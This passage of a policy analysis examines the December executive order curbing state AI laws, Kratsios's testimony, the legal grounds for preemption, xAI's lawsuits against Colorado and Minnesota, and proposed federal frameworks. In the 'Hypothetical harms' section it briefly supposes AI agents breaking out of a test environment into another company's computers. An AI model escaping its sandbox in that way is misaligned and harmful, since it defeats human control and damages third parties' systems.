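The bill's Senate sponsor, Republican Michael McKell, said the White House had expressed national security concerns. He did not explain them when asked, according to KUER (2026), a Utah public radio station. The bill had passed its committee unanimously but did not become law.

The memo is consistent with what the subcommittee heard about sandboxes, since a White House can like one Utah policy and dislike another. But "unfixable" is a strong word for a transparency bill. If the White House wanted to divide the work with friendly states, it would presumably name the clauses it objected to.

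### How far the carve-outs reach

Kratsios relied on the order's text in two of his replies, but in both cases it supports him less than he implied.

Kratsios told Beyer that deciding which state laws were onerous was the Commerce Secretary's job, and he offered no criterion for the decision. The order does leave that decision to the Secretary, but it also guarantees Kratsios a say, so he could have told Beyer what he planned to recommend.

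In his second reply, Kratsios cited the carve-outs for child safety, AI infrastructure and state purchasing to both Obernolte and Beyer. He correctly described them to Obernolte as limits on "any proposed legislation". But Beyer had asked about lawsuits and the loss of broadband money, and the reply didn't answer his question because the carve-outs don't apply to either.

Several accounts of the order blurred this distinction. IAPP reported that lawful state actions in the three areas "will not be touched under the order". The technology law firm ZwillGen told clients in *Trump Executive Order Targets State AI Laws* (2025) that child safety protections were "explicitly carved out from federal preemption efforts". McKenzie correctly described the carve-outs as a limit on the legislation that Kratsios and Sacks were to draft.

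A state might require chatbot companies to check whether a user is a child and, if so, to block sexual conversations. Kratsios and Sacks cannot propose a bill that overrides this law if it is "otherwise lawful". But the Attorney General could still sue the state, and Commerce could put the law on its list. If Commerce lists it, the state would lose its share of the leftover broadband money, as far as federal law allows. S&P Global reported that construction would take roughly $21 billion of the $42.45 billion fund, so that share could be large. An agency could also ask the state to stop enforcing the law in return for a grant.

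The words "otherwise lawful" weaken the protection further. If the Justice Department believes an age-check law violates the First Amendment, the administration can say the law was never lawful, so even the draft bill's carve-out doesn't cover it.

Morrison Foerster (2025) wrote that it was unclear whether Commerce's list would include New York's and California's laws on companion chatbots, the latter known as SB 243. The administration seems unlikely to go to court against a law that deals only with child safety, because the case would be very hard to defend politically. Laws that combine child safety with something the administration dislikes are at greater risk. Utah's bill did this, and the White House opposed it despite its child-protection plans.

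A state law on deepfakes of adults has even less protection, since it fits none of the named carve-outs and the draft bill could override it as well. Kratsios and Sacks could spare such laws under the order's open-ended category of "other topics," but the order doesn't require them to. Kratsios had told Lofgren that Trump's signature on the Take It Down Act proved the administration would accept guardrails. The act is a reason to think the administration would leave deepfake laws alone, but states can't rely on it as a legal exemption.

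### Whom the state laws cover

The claim about small companies is easier to test than most of the two sides' claims, because we can check whether a law applies to a ten-person company. The evidence is mixed, both in the laws Democrats cited as good examples and in New York's law on advanced AI models.

| Law | Who has to comply | Small companies |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, on the most advanced models | Developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations; the heaviest duties begin above $500 million in annual revenue | Outside it in practice |
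| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Large developers of advanced models, also above $500 million in revenue | Exempt |
| California's law on detecting AI content | Providers of generative AI with more than a million monthly users | Mostly exempt |
| California's law on disclosing training data | Developers that offer generative AI to Californians | Covered |
| New York's companion law | Any operator of an AI companion | Covered |
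| Colorado's 2024 law, now replaced | Developers and users of high-risk systems | Users with fewer than 50 employees could escape some duties |
| Colorado's 2026 law | Developers and users of tools that influence consequential decisions | Covered |

The start-up argument is very weak for the most advanced models. Training a model with 10^26 operations costs at least tens of millions of dollars, and a company that can afford that can afford a lawyer. The patchwork of state laws on these models is also small. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) found that California, New York and Illinois had passed such laws, all built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The institute generally favours free markets, but its report calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes too fast for detailed rules.

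Utah's bill also undercuts the administration's argument about small companies. According to PYMNTS, it applied only to models trained at the highest levels of computing power and capped penalties at $1 million. Hardly any start-up would have had to do anything to comply. The White House may have had other reasons to oppose the bill, such as McKell's unexplained security concerns or a wish to leave all regulation of advanced models to the federal government, but protecting small companies can't have been the main one.

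Kratsios's argument is stronger for the entries further down the table. Two people who build a companion app must give the notices New York requires and have a protocol for users who talk about suicide. In California, a small developer of generative AI must publish information about its training data, as Google must. These requirements may well be worthwhile, but the companies have to pay to meet them.

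Colorado is the best example for his side. The 2024 law excused users with fewer than 50 employees from some of its heavier paperwork if they met certain conditions. The replacement has no small-business exemption, according to National Law Review, and it drops the safe harbour for companies that follow a recognized framework such as NIST's. The safe harbour helped companies facing different state laws because they could adopt one national framework and cite it in Colorado. But the new law requires less overall. Developers must document what a tool is for, what kinds of data trained it and where it fails, while companies using the tool must mainly inform consumers and respect their rights. A small lender could be better or worse off depending on whether it qualified for the old exemption.

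That lender is also a different kind of small company from the ones Kratsios talked about, which make AI. Far more small businesses use AI than build it, and he told Rivas that AI could have a "quite dramatic" effect on companies with only a handful of employees. A law about hiring or lending software could reach many of the businesses that use AI, including some that have never considered themselves AI companies. His argument would have been stronger if he had based it on them.

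### What privacy law did to small firms

Neither Kratsios at the hearing nor Trump in the order gave a figure for what state AI laws cost a start-up. The closest evidence comes from privacy law, because it is older and affects many of the same companies.

In 2019 Berkeley Economic Advising and Research, a consultancy working for California's justice department, estimated the initial cost of complying with the California Consumer Privacy Act. The estimate was about $50,000 for a company with fewer than 20 employees and $2 million for one with more than 500. On those figures, a company of ten would pay $5,000 per employee and a company of 10,000 would pay $200. These are forecasts rather than measured costs, but they fit the pattern Kratsios described.

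Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in May 2018. In *Privacy and Market Concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023) tracked which outside technology suppliers more than 27,000 popular websites used for services such as advertising and audience measurement. In the week after the law took effect, the websites' use of these suppliers for visitors in the EU fell by 15 percent. Websites were more likely to keep the biggest suppliers, so market concentration rose by 17 percent, and Google and Facebook gained relative to their rivals. The overall effect had faded by the end of 2018, but it lasted in advertising, the category regulators watched most closely.

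*The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2021) compared venture capital deals in the EU and the United States before and after the law. European companies completed fewer funding rounds and raised less money relative to American ones, and the effect was stronger for newer ventures. The comparison assumes that European and American investment would have moved in parallel without the law, and it covers only the short run.

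Together, these findings make Kratsios's general point quite plausible. A demanding rule can help the largest companies even when it was meant to restrain them.

The GDPR is a single law for the whole European Union. It replaced differing national laws, so it is much closer to the "one rule" that Trump wants than to a patchwork. The two studies are therefore evidence that strict regulation can hurt small companies, but they can't show that 50 regulators hurt them more than one. If anything, they suggest that a strict national AI law could do the same damage. The administration wants the single national law to be light, but then much of the relief for start-ups would come from the lighter requirements.

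The GDPR is also a poor comparison for state laws on the largest models. It applies to small companies that handle personal data, with only limited exceptions, whereas SB 53 and the RAISE Act leave small companies out by design. The comparison fits the companion law and Colorado's new law better, because they have no such exclusion.

State privacy laws would make a better test, because some twenty states have comprehensive ones and they differ. A researcher could compare small companies that sell in many of those states with similar companies that sell in one. However, many of the laws exempt companies that handle few residents' data. These exemptions suggest a narrower remedy for the problem Kratsios describes: exempt small companies from the state laws that still cover them. This wouldn't help a medium-sized company just above the threshold, and a small company's chatbot can be as harmful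 as a large company's. But it would relieve much of the burden on start-ups without overriding state laws.

### Hypothetical harms

In his answer to Whitesides, Kratsios questioned whether some rules have any benefit to weigh against their cost to start-ups. Whitesides had said it was "probably irresponsible not to have a plan" for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with less and less human help. Kratsios preferred research to rules, and said that regulating "hypothetical harms that have not been proven in any demonstrable way" would hurt the AI economy and could do more harm than good.

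This view is defensible, because legislators who write rules for a danger nobody has seen may pick the wrong danger, and companies bear the cost either way. Whitesides replied, "We'll see." Beyer returned to the subject at the end of the hearing and said "what's theoretical today could be real tomorrow".

AI agents under test might, however, break out of their test environment and into another company's computers. Kratsios could call that harm hypothetical before the first break-in, and no one could demonstrate it until the agents were already inside.

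A state law would not necessarily prevent such a break-in either. The laws in California, New York and Illinois mostly make developers publish their safety plans and report what goes wrong.

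## Whether the government can curb state AI laws without Congress

The federal government can sue a state without permission from Congress. Sovereign immunity protects states from most private lawsuits, but not from suits by the United States. The law firm Ropes & Gray gives recent examples, including suits against Texas and Iowa over immigration laws and against Missouri over a law that declared federal gun rules invalid. Presidents of both parties have brought such cases. Part of the December order simply tells the Attorney General to file lawsuits, so Lofgren can't have been entirely right when she called the order unconstitutional.

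Winning those lawsuits is harder. The task force is supposed to challenge state laws that are inconsistent with the president's policy, but states are free to disagree with it. In *Kansas v. Garcia* (2020), the Supreme Court explained that the Constitution puts federal laws above state laws, "not the criminal law enforcement priorities or preferences of federal officers". The Justice Department therefore has to show that a state AI law breaks the Constitution, a federal statute or a valid federal regulation.

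### Preemption without a federal AI law

Congress can override state laws expressly. A court can also infer that Congress meant to override a state law, either because nobody could obey both the state and federal laws or because the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to do. In *Arizona v. United States* (2012), Arizona had made it a crime for unauthorised immigrants to seek work. Congress had chosen to punish employers instead, and the Court held that Arizona's penalty interfered with that choice.

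Congress has made no comparable choice about AI in general. In the order, Trump refers to preemption by "existing Federal regulations" but doesn't name any. Ropes & Gray adds that Congress twice declined to ban state AI laws, which could suggest that it doesn't want to stop states from regulating AI. That is modest evidence, because courts are wary of reading much into failed bills. But the Justice Department has to find a conflict with something Congress did pass, and Congress has passed little about AI so far.

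A federal agency could try to create a conflict with state law by issuing a rule, but only if Congress has given it power over the subject. The order proposes the FCC for this role. Section 253 of the Communications Act lets the FCC override state laws that stop companies from providing a "telecommunications service", which roughly means carrying other people's messages. A chatbot that composes its own answers doesn't obviously qualify.

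When the FCC repealed its net neutrality rules for broadband providers, it tried to forbid states from adopting their own. The federal appeals court in Washington threw out that prohibition in *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019), reasoning that an agency without authority to regulate something cannot stop states from regulating it. An FCC disclosure standard for AI models would face the same objection.

The FTC route has a different weakness. States have long enforced their own consumer protection laws alongside the FTC Act, often in cooperation with the FTC, so it is hard to argue that Congress meant the act to displace them.

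### Burdens on interstate commerce

The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce between the states. Courts have inferred that states may not burden that commerce too heavily even when Congress has not acted, a doctrine called the dormant Commerce Clause. It is the most natural legal basis for Trump's complaint about state laws that reach beyond state borders.

The leading case is *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), which concerned California's ban on selling pork from the offspring of sows kept in cramped pens. Nearly all the pork Californians eat comes from other states, but all nine justices rejected the producers' main argument, that a state law is almost automatically invalid if its practical effect is to control business elsewhere. A law that treats local and outside companies alike is much less likely to be struck down than one that favours locals, and Ropes &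 Gray notes that most state AI laws don't favour local developers.

The case left the government a possible argument under an older test from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), which lets courts strike down a state law whose burden on interstate commerce clearly outweighs its local benefits. The pork producers lost on that point too, but four justices would have let that claim proceed. A fifth, Amy Coney Barrett, thought they had plausibly alleged a substantial burden but that judges couldn't weigh it against the treatment of pigs. An AI company with good evidence of its costs might do better.

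States can answer that a company is free to change its product in just one state. Ropes & Gray thinks this argument may be stronger for AI models than for websites, because companies may find it easier to restrict a model by location. That seems right for a rule requiring an on-screen notice, but much less convincing for a rule about how a model is trained, since developers will usually train one model for the whole country.

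### Free speech

The First Amendment is probably the biggest threat to the transparency laws that states now favour, because a law that makes a company publish something compels it to speak. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), states can more easily defend laws that require a business to disclose plain facts about what it sells. New York's AI companion law requires a reminder that the user isn't talking to a human, which looks like that kind of fact. A duty to report the risk of "algorithmic discrimination" is easier to attack, because people disagree about what counts as discrimination.

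Companies can also argue that a model's answers are the company's own speech, and that a state therefore cannot force changes to them. The courts have not settled this. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said that the First Amendment covers a social media company's choices about which posts to show. Justice Barrett wondered in a separate opinion whether that would still hold if the company left the choices to an AI.

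The Justice Department would have difficulty bringing even a strong free speech claim, because the right belongs to the company. The federal government generally needs a statute before it can sue to enforce someone else's constitutional rights. A federal appeals court dismissed a Justice Department suit over police brutality for roughly this reason in *United States v. City of Philadelphia* (1980). In practice, the department can wait for a company to sue and then support it.

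### The broadband money

Lofgren's objection is at its strongest against the funding conditions.

Congress may attach conditions to the money it gives states. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Supreme Court let Congress withhold 5 percent of certain highway funds from states with a drinking age below 21. The justices said that such a condition must be clear and related to the purpose of the money, and must not make a state violate the Constitution or amount to compulsion. A law on hiring software has a weaker connection to broadband than a drinking age has to road safety, though Trump argues in the order that AI applications need fast networks and that fragmented state rules could hold back both.

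States would struggle to show compulsion. In *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012), the Court found compulsion when Congress threatened to take away all of a state's Medicaid funding, which made up more than a tenth of the average state budget. By S&P Global's figures, the BEAD money left after construction would average a one-time payment of roughly $400 million per state. Losing that money would hurt a state, but the state could still balance its budget.

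The larger problem is that the president set this condition, whereas Congress set the one in *Dole*. When Congress created BEAD in 2021, it did not make the money depend on a state's AI laws. In his first term, Trump similarly ordered agencies to deny grants to cities that would not help enforce immigration law. In *City and County of San Francisco v. Trump* (2018), a federal appeals court held that he could not do this without authority from Congress. That order had a clause limiting it to what the law allowed, similar to the wording the December order relies on, but the judges did not think the clause made it lawful.

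The December order also has an unfavorable parallel in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952), in which the Supreme Court stopped Harry Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War. Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a president's power is weakest when he acts against the will of Congress, and several justices noted that Congress had considered and rejected allowing such seizures. Similarly, in July 2025 the Senate voted down a moratorium on state AI laws that used this same broadband fund as leverage.

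Congress left the Commerce Department some discretion over how states may spend their leftover money. In reply, Commerce could argue it is using that discretion to protect the programme's goals. A court might accept this if officials were rejecting a poor spending plan, but the argument would be harder to defend if they rejected a good plan because the state also regulates chatbots.

The condition on other grants is harder to judge. An agency that announces it before a state applies has at least given fair warning, and some grant statutes give officials a lot of discretion. But each agency would need authority from its own statute, so the condition could be lawful for only some grants.

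Lofgren was therefore wrong if she meant the lawsuits and probably right if she meant the broadband money. But no court can settle the question until a state has an injury to sue over. In July 2025, in *Trump v. American Federation of Government Employees*, the Supreme Court let agencies plan staff cuts under an executive order because the order was probably lawful, and it left the legality of the plans for later. A state that sued over the December order before losing any money could get a similar ruling. Weiser threatened to sue if Commerce withheld the funds.

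### What the agencies did

On 9 January, a day before the administration's first deadline and five days before Kratsios testified, the Attorney General created the AI Litigation Task Force in a memo to all staff, the Justice Department's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026). The Attorney General or a designee chairs the task force, and its members come from the Solicitor General's office, the Civil Division and the department's senior leadership. The memo repeats the order's legal grounds but leaves out the words "in the Attorney General's judgment", so a law must simply be "otherwise unlawful", though this makes little practical difference.

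Commerce was much slower. Its list of onerous state laws was due on 11 March. The department had still not released it by 29 April, according to *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, 2026). Without the list, Commerce had no states to exclude from the broadband money, and the FCC's deadline had not started to run.

In mid-June, Levy reported that the White House had given no sign of withholding money from any state. At the end of November, Broadband Breakfast listed the year's main attempts to override state AI laws: the order itself, a legislative framework the White House published in March, and a policy statement the FTC proposed in July. The list did not include an FCC rule.

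Levy also wrote that the White House had given no sign of going to court against a state AI law. This seems to conflict with events in Colorado, where the Justice Department had joined a lawsuit seven weeks earlier. Perhaps Levy did not count that lawsuit because the department joined a company's case instead of starting its own.

In November the department set up another AI group to coordinate criminal and civil enforcement involving AI. The group is also the department's main link to the White House's Super Intelligence Force, according to *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026). *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that Trump had launched the Super Intelligence Force in October under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, who promised an assessment of AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days.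 Policing AI misuse is a different job from challenging state laws, so the new group looks like an addition to the January task force, not a replacement.

### Colorado's law and xAI's lawsuit

Colorado's 2024 law, SB24-205, covered AI systems that make, or are a substantial factor in making, important decisions about people, such as who gets a job, a loan or a place to live. Developers had to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. They also had to disclose the risks to business customers and the public, and tell the state attorney general if they learned that discrimination had occurred or was reasonably likely. Companies that used the systems had to manage the risks, assess the systems' impact and notify consumers.

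A mortgage broker might use Grok to help process loan applications, a use xAI mentions. If Grok unlawfully disadvantaged applicants of one race, the broker could be liable for using it and xAI for failing to take reasonable care. xAI put the penalty at $20,000 per violation.

xAI sued Weiser on 9 April 2026. Its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) argued that the law would violate the First Amendment by making the company alter Grok's answers to fit the state's views on racial justice. It also called terms such as "high-risk artificial intelligence system" unconstitutionally vague. xAI, which has no offices in Colorado, added a commerce argument designed to get around the pork case, claiming that the state was directly regulating conduct outside its borders, not merely influencing it. The law protected any Colorado resident, so it could apply when a Texas employer used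 software built in California to screen an applicant from Denver.

xAI's most effective witnesses were Colorado's own officials. Governor Polis had expressed "reservations" when he signed the law in May 2024, and warned about a patchwork of state rules in much the same terms that Kratsios later used. Weiser, the defendant, had said in August 2025 that the law was "really problematic" and needed fixing. These quotations are embarrassing for the state, but they are mostly about whether the law was wise. A governor can sign a bad law that is perfectly constitutional.

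The Justice Department asked to join the case on 24 April, and the judge agreed the same day. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) reported that it was the department's first intervention in a case against a state AI law. The Justice Department (2026) argued that Colorado was violating the Equal Protection Clause, which limits a state's power to treat people differently by race or sex. It used neither of the specific grounds Trump had suggested in the order, interstate commerce and preemption. Harmeet Dhillon, head of the department's Civil Rights Division, said that laws making AI companies "infect their products with woke DEI ideology" were illegal.

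The department had a practical reason for choosing this argument. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 gives the United States an unconditional right to join an equal protection case if the Attorney General certifies that the case is of general public importance. The judge relied on that provision, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*. The department could therefore join the case without Commerce's list, the FCC or a new federal AI law. Its press release did not mention the January task force, as Cooper and colleagues pointed out, so it is unclear how much of the work the task force did.

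The equal protection claim had two parts. First, the department objected that Colorado held companies responsible for unintentional disparities between groups. It reasoned that a company facing liability would adjust its system by race or sex to even out the results, and that the state would in effect be requiring discrimination. The argument is serious, and Justice Antonin Scalia raised a version of it about employment law in 2009. But federal law has long held employers responsible for unjustified disparities they didn't intend, so a court that fully accepted the argument could put part of federal civil rights law in doubt too. Colorado could also point out that its definition covered only "unlawful" differential treatment or impact.

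The department's second objection was to an exemption, which its press release described as a carve-out for discriminatory algorithms designed to advance diversity. The text that Cooper and colleagues quote is much narrower. It exempted systems whose sole purpose was "expanding an applicant, customer, or participant pool" to increase diversity or redress past discrimination. Advertising a job to more people is different from choosing among those who apply. The exemption might still have been vulnerable to a legal challenge, since the Supreme Court has become very suspicious of racial preferences.

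The federal government was also xAI's customer, so it was helping a supplier fight a law about whether that supplier's product treats people fairly. In its complaint, xAI says it makes Grok available to governments nationwide, and Lofgren and Friedman had asked Kratsios about its federal contracts in January. This does not show that the contracts prompted the intervention. Colorado's law was the only state law Trump had named in the order, so the department had reason to challenge it regardless of who sued first.

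### How the law changed without a ruling

Three days after the intervention, the court put the case on hold. xAI, the Justice Department and Weiser had all asked for the pause, partly because the legislature might replace the law before it took effect, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026). In *Minute Order* (2026), Magistrate Judge Chung barred Weiser from enforcing the 2024 law, or any replacement passed in that session, until after a ruling on xAI's request for an injunction. He did not consider whether the law was constitutional.

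The order stops Weiser from starting any enforcement under the law against anyone, not just xAI. It also covers violations up to 14 days after the ruling, so he can't punish companies after the case ends for what they did in the meantime.

When xAI sued, nobody had introduced a bill that session to amend the law, but the legislature then moved quickly. On 9 May the state House passed a replacement, SB26-189, by 57 votes to 6, according to PPC Land's *Colorado passes SB 26-189* (2026), and Polis signed it five days later. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), which campaigns for privacy and civil liberties, complained that the new law removed "many important safety and testing requirements", Broadband Breakfast reported.

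The administration seems only partly responsible for Colorado's decision to weaken its AI law. The timing suggests that the lawsuit and the intervention added urgency. But Polis, Weiser and the law's sponsor had promised to revise it in June 2024, when Joe Biden was still president, and legislators had already delayed it in August 2025 because they couldn't agree on a new version. Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored both laws, told CBS News (2026) that the first was "pretty aggressive" and that he may have been ahead of his time. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) connects the change to wider worries about overregulation, citing the European Union's decision to delay its AI Act as well as Trump's campaign. Colorado would probably have weakened the law eventually, but federal pressure may explain why it managed to do so in May.

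The lawsuit has continued even though the law xAI challenged is being replaced. Weiser's office published proposed rules for the replacement on 11 August and scheduled a hearing for 26 October (Mills, 2026, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*). xAI must ask for its injunction within 28 days of the final rules. By 16 November it had not done so, and the only activity on the docket since April was a lawyer's withdrawal.

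If the new law takes effect in January as planned, companies will have legal duties that Weiser can't enforce until the court rules. xAI may also have to rewrite its complaint, which the court order allows. The equal protection argument was against the duty to prevent disparities and the diversity exemption, so it applies to much less of a law built mainly around notices and documentation.

### Minnesota's ban on undressing apps

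Kratsios had told Lofgren and Beyer that the administration would accept some guardrails, and the White House told Levy that it wouldn't target state laws that protect consumers and children. In August 2026 the Justice Department filed a brief in a case that tested this assurance.

On 7 May, Minnesota enacted a ban on AI tools that let users "nudify" people, or turn ordinary pictures of them into realistic nude ones. Legislators voted for it 197 to 1, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026). The penalty is $500,000 per violation. xAI sued on 27 July, five days before the ban took effect, arguing that it restricted too much lawful speech.

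On 18 August the Justice Department filed a statement of interest, which lets the government give a court its views without becoming a party. The department argued that Minnesota's law went further than federal law and warned that heavy state rules could slow the AI industry, according to The Next Web's *The Justice Department is backing xAI against Minnesota’s nudify ban*. It took no position on whether the judge should block the law. The filing was a milder step than the one in Colorado, but the order's carve-outs did not prevent it because they apply only to the draft legislation.

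On 4 September, the judge refused to block the ban. He criticised xAI for waiting nearly three months after the law passed, writing that a company with a genuine fear of irreparable harm "would have acted more quickly". He also found that the public interest tipped "steeply" towards the state, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. But he did not discuss whether the free speech argument was likely to succeed, so the ruling gives little indication of how other state AI laws would fare. xAI appealed the same day.

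xAI had also sued California in December 2025 over its law on disclosing training data. A district judge denied an injunction there too, and the company's appeal was pending in April, Cooper and colleagues reported.

### How the predictions have held up

Critics such as DeSantis, who said an executive order could not cancel state laws, have been right so far. EPIC's director, Alan Butler, wrote four days after Trump signed the order that the president had no authority to "eliminate" state laws. The administration's biggest success is the repeal of Colorado's 2024 law by the state's own legislature.

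The order has not deterred the states, either. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a data privacy think tank, told Levy that state legislators had introduced more AI bills in 2026 than the year before, and that Republicans were among the sponsors. The Illinois legislature passed its law on advanced AI models almost unanimously. Its sponsor, Mary Edly-Allen, said of the threat, "I don't know if you've met Illinois, but we're pretty independent." Utah's failed transparency bill suggests, though, that a Republican legislature may be more sensitive to the White House's wishes.

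The Democrats' more alarming predictions have less support. Lofgren warned that the administration would redirect billions of dollars, and Rivas warned that it would withhold broadband money at its whim. By mid-June, five months after the hearing, there was no sign of either. They could reply that the administration could still apply the condition, and that a state legislature might back down before losing any money.

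Ropes & Gray expected a "spate of litigation" and thought the order might encourage companies to sue in the hope of federal support. The second point has held up well, though mostly because of xAI, which brought the cases in Colorado, Minnesota and California. The Justice Department supported it in Colorado and Minnesota, to different degrees.

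## Whether Congress has passed rules to replace those of the states

By early December 2026, Congress had not passed a law to replace the states' AI rules. In January, Kratsios promised a proposal and Beyer offered to help write a national framework. The White House and members of both parties have since produced several plans. The later plans would require much more of AI companies than the first and take much less power from the states.

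### The White House proposal of March

On 20 March, nine weeks after the hearing, the administration published the proposal that Trump had ordered from Sacks and Kratsios, which was four pages of recommendations rather than a bill. The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked Congress to stop states from regulating AI development and from penalizing developers when somebody else uses their models to break the law. It also said states should not "unduly burden" people who use AI for something that would be legal without it.

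That last idea is the least familiar. A landlord who chooses between two tenants without AI doesn't have to write an impact assessment, but Colorado's 2024 law would have required annual assessments from a business that used AI to make the same choice. Kraus (2026), in *White House AI Framework Proposes Industry-Friendly Legislation*, suggested that the administration had laws like Colorado's in mind. Responding in an interview to a New York bill on chatbots that practise licensed professions such as law, Kratsios suggested that the idea would also cover state laws "banning particular verticals". This seems to stretch the text, because an unlicensed human can't practise law either.

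The proposal would leave states their general laws, their zoning powers over data centres and their rules on their own use of AI. It is less clear whether it would spare all their child safety laws. Kratsios had assured Beyer in January that the legislation would leave lawful state child safety laws alone, as the December order required. The March text protects "generally applicable" laws on children, such as bans on child sexual abuse material. Kraus pointed out that this could leave laws written specifically about AI and children open to preemption. If so, Kratsios and Sacks proposed to override laws that Trump had told them to spare. But the text also mentions "particular laws to protect children", so it could also be read as protecting those laws.

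The administration did propose some new duties for companies. Services that children are likely to use would have to check users' ages, perhaps by asking a parent, and include features that reduce the risk of sexual exploitation and self-harm. For the most advanced models, it asked only that national security agencies have the expertise to understand them and plan for their dangers. Developers would not have to publish safety plans or report accidents, as they must under California and New York law. The Democrats' complaint from January fits this part of the proposal well, since it would remove binding state rules without replacing them with binding federal ones.

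House Republican leaders, including Babin, immediately promised to act on the proposal, according to Roll Call's *White House AI framework calls for preemption of state laws* (2026). But Republican Marsha Blackburn had released a different draft that week, which would make AI developers responsible for designing their products to prevent harm to users. The White House had warned Congress against "open-ended liability".

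Four days later, Kratsios urged Congress to pass the framework. Bloomberg Government's *Trump's AI Advisers Urge Congress to Pass National Set of Rules* (2026) quoted him as saying that certainty for innovators was "something that only Congress can provide". Lofgren had also pointed to legislation on the day Trump signed the December order, when she said he could work with both parties to "debate and pass a federal standard", according to the House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Slams Trump White House for Illegal Plan* (2025). She appears to have made no public statement about the March proposal.

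On the day it came out, Beyer responded by introducing the GUARDRAILS Act, U.S. House of Representatives' *H.R. 8031* (2026), to repeal the December order. Seven of the eleven Democrats who had spoken at the January hearing sponsored the bill, but Lofgren did not. The bill had almost no chance of becoming law, because either Trump would have had to sign the repeal of his own order or two-thirds of both houses would have had to override his veto.

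Beyer accused the White House of trying to eliminate state laws "without setting even minimally acceptable federal guardrails" (Office of Congressman Don Beyer, *Beyer, Matsui, Lieu, Jacobs, McClain Delaney Introduce Legislation*). He had taken the same position in January. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, was milder, welcoming the parts of the White House AI framework on child safety and energy costs but calling the framework as a whole a "half-measure" (Office of Congressman Josh Gottheimer, *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Framework*, 2026).

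In February, Obernolte said he hoped Congress could skip a moratorium and pass preemption and federal regulation together "in the same piece of legislation", according to Route Fifty's *AI moratorium was never a 'long-term solution,' lawmaker says* (2026). The March proposal had plenty of preemption but not much regulation. His own draft, eleven weeks later, had much more regulation.

### The Obernolte and Trahan draft

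Obernolte needed a Democratic partner and found one in Lori Trahan of Massachusetts. She wrote that Mythos, a model Anthropic had announced in April, had persuaded her to support a bill. Its ability to break into computer systems had alarmed many people in Washington. On 4 June the two released the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act as a 269-page discussion draft, seeking comments before introducing it. Two more Democrats, Scott Peters of California and Suhas Subramanyam, joined them, along with two Republicans (Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026)).

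The draft would place the heaviest duties on developers that build the most advanced models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. Each would have to publish a plan for handling catastrophic risks and then follow it. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the draft defines such a risk as a foreseeable danger of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in property damage.

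The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's model-testing office, would administer the system. A developer would have to report a serious safety incident to it within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people were in imminent danger. The office would also license private auditors, and the large developers would have to hire them to check their compliance and the quality of their safeguards. Fines could reach $1 million a day, and state attorneys general could seek an injunction, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*.

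In return, Congress would override for three years any state law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. Trahan's office named five laws in its *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), including the three on advanced models: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. Her office said the draft would "federalize" these three. Roll Call noted that the bill's text does not distinguish between federalizing a state law and preempting it.

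The other two were Californian. One was AB 2013, on disclosing training data, which Trahan's office criticized for covering start-ups as well as large companies. The other was part of SB 942, which requires companies to mark images, audio and video as AI-generated. Small companies are already mostly exempt from SB 942. NIST would write voluntary standards to replace that part of the law.

The Democrats' complaint about overriding states first and regulating later applied to only part of the draft. Congress would have replaced the three state laws on advanced models with similar, though not identical, federal duties. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) pointed out that New York and Illinois require companies to report serious incidents within 72 hours and allow fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. Under the draft, a company that discovered the theft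 of its model would usually have had 15 days to tell the government instead of three. For training data and watermarks, however, companies would have faced fewer binding rules than before.

The draft might affect more than those five laws. Trahan presented it as putting Washington in charge of how companies build models and leaving states in charge of how people use them. But the Future of Privacy Forum warned that many state laws do not clearly separate the two. New York's reminder that an AI companion isn't human would probably survive because it concerns how a company offers its product. A state law that made developers train companion models not to encourage self-harm would be much less likely to survive.

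Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI liked the federal rules but opposed the bill. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework for advanced AI so far and argued that the Commerce Department could do things that states can't. California, for instance, has to accept what he called a "barebones" safety framework from xAI because the document meets the requirements of SB 53. Under the draft, Commerce could set a minimum quality for such documents.

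Licensing auditors could make a similar difference. Illinois lets AI companies choose and pay their own auditors, and Bullock expected the auditors to compete by causing their customers as little trouble as possible. Federal rules on conflicts of interest could prevent that. But he found no clear penalty in the draft for a company whose auditor concluded that its safeguards were inadequate. He also doubted that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick would make the work a priority.

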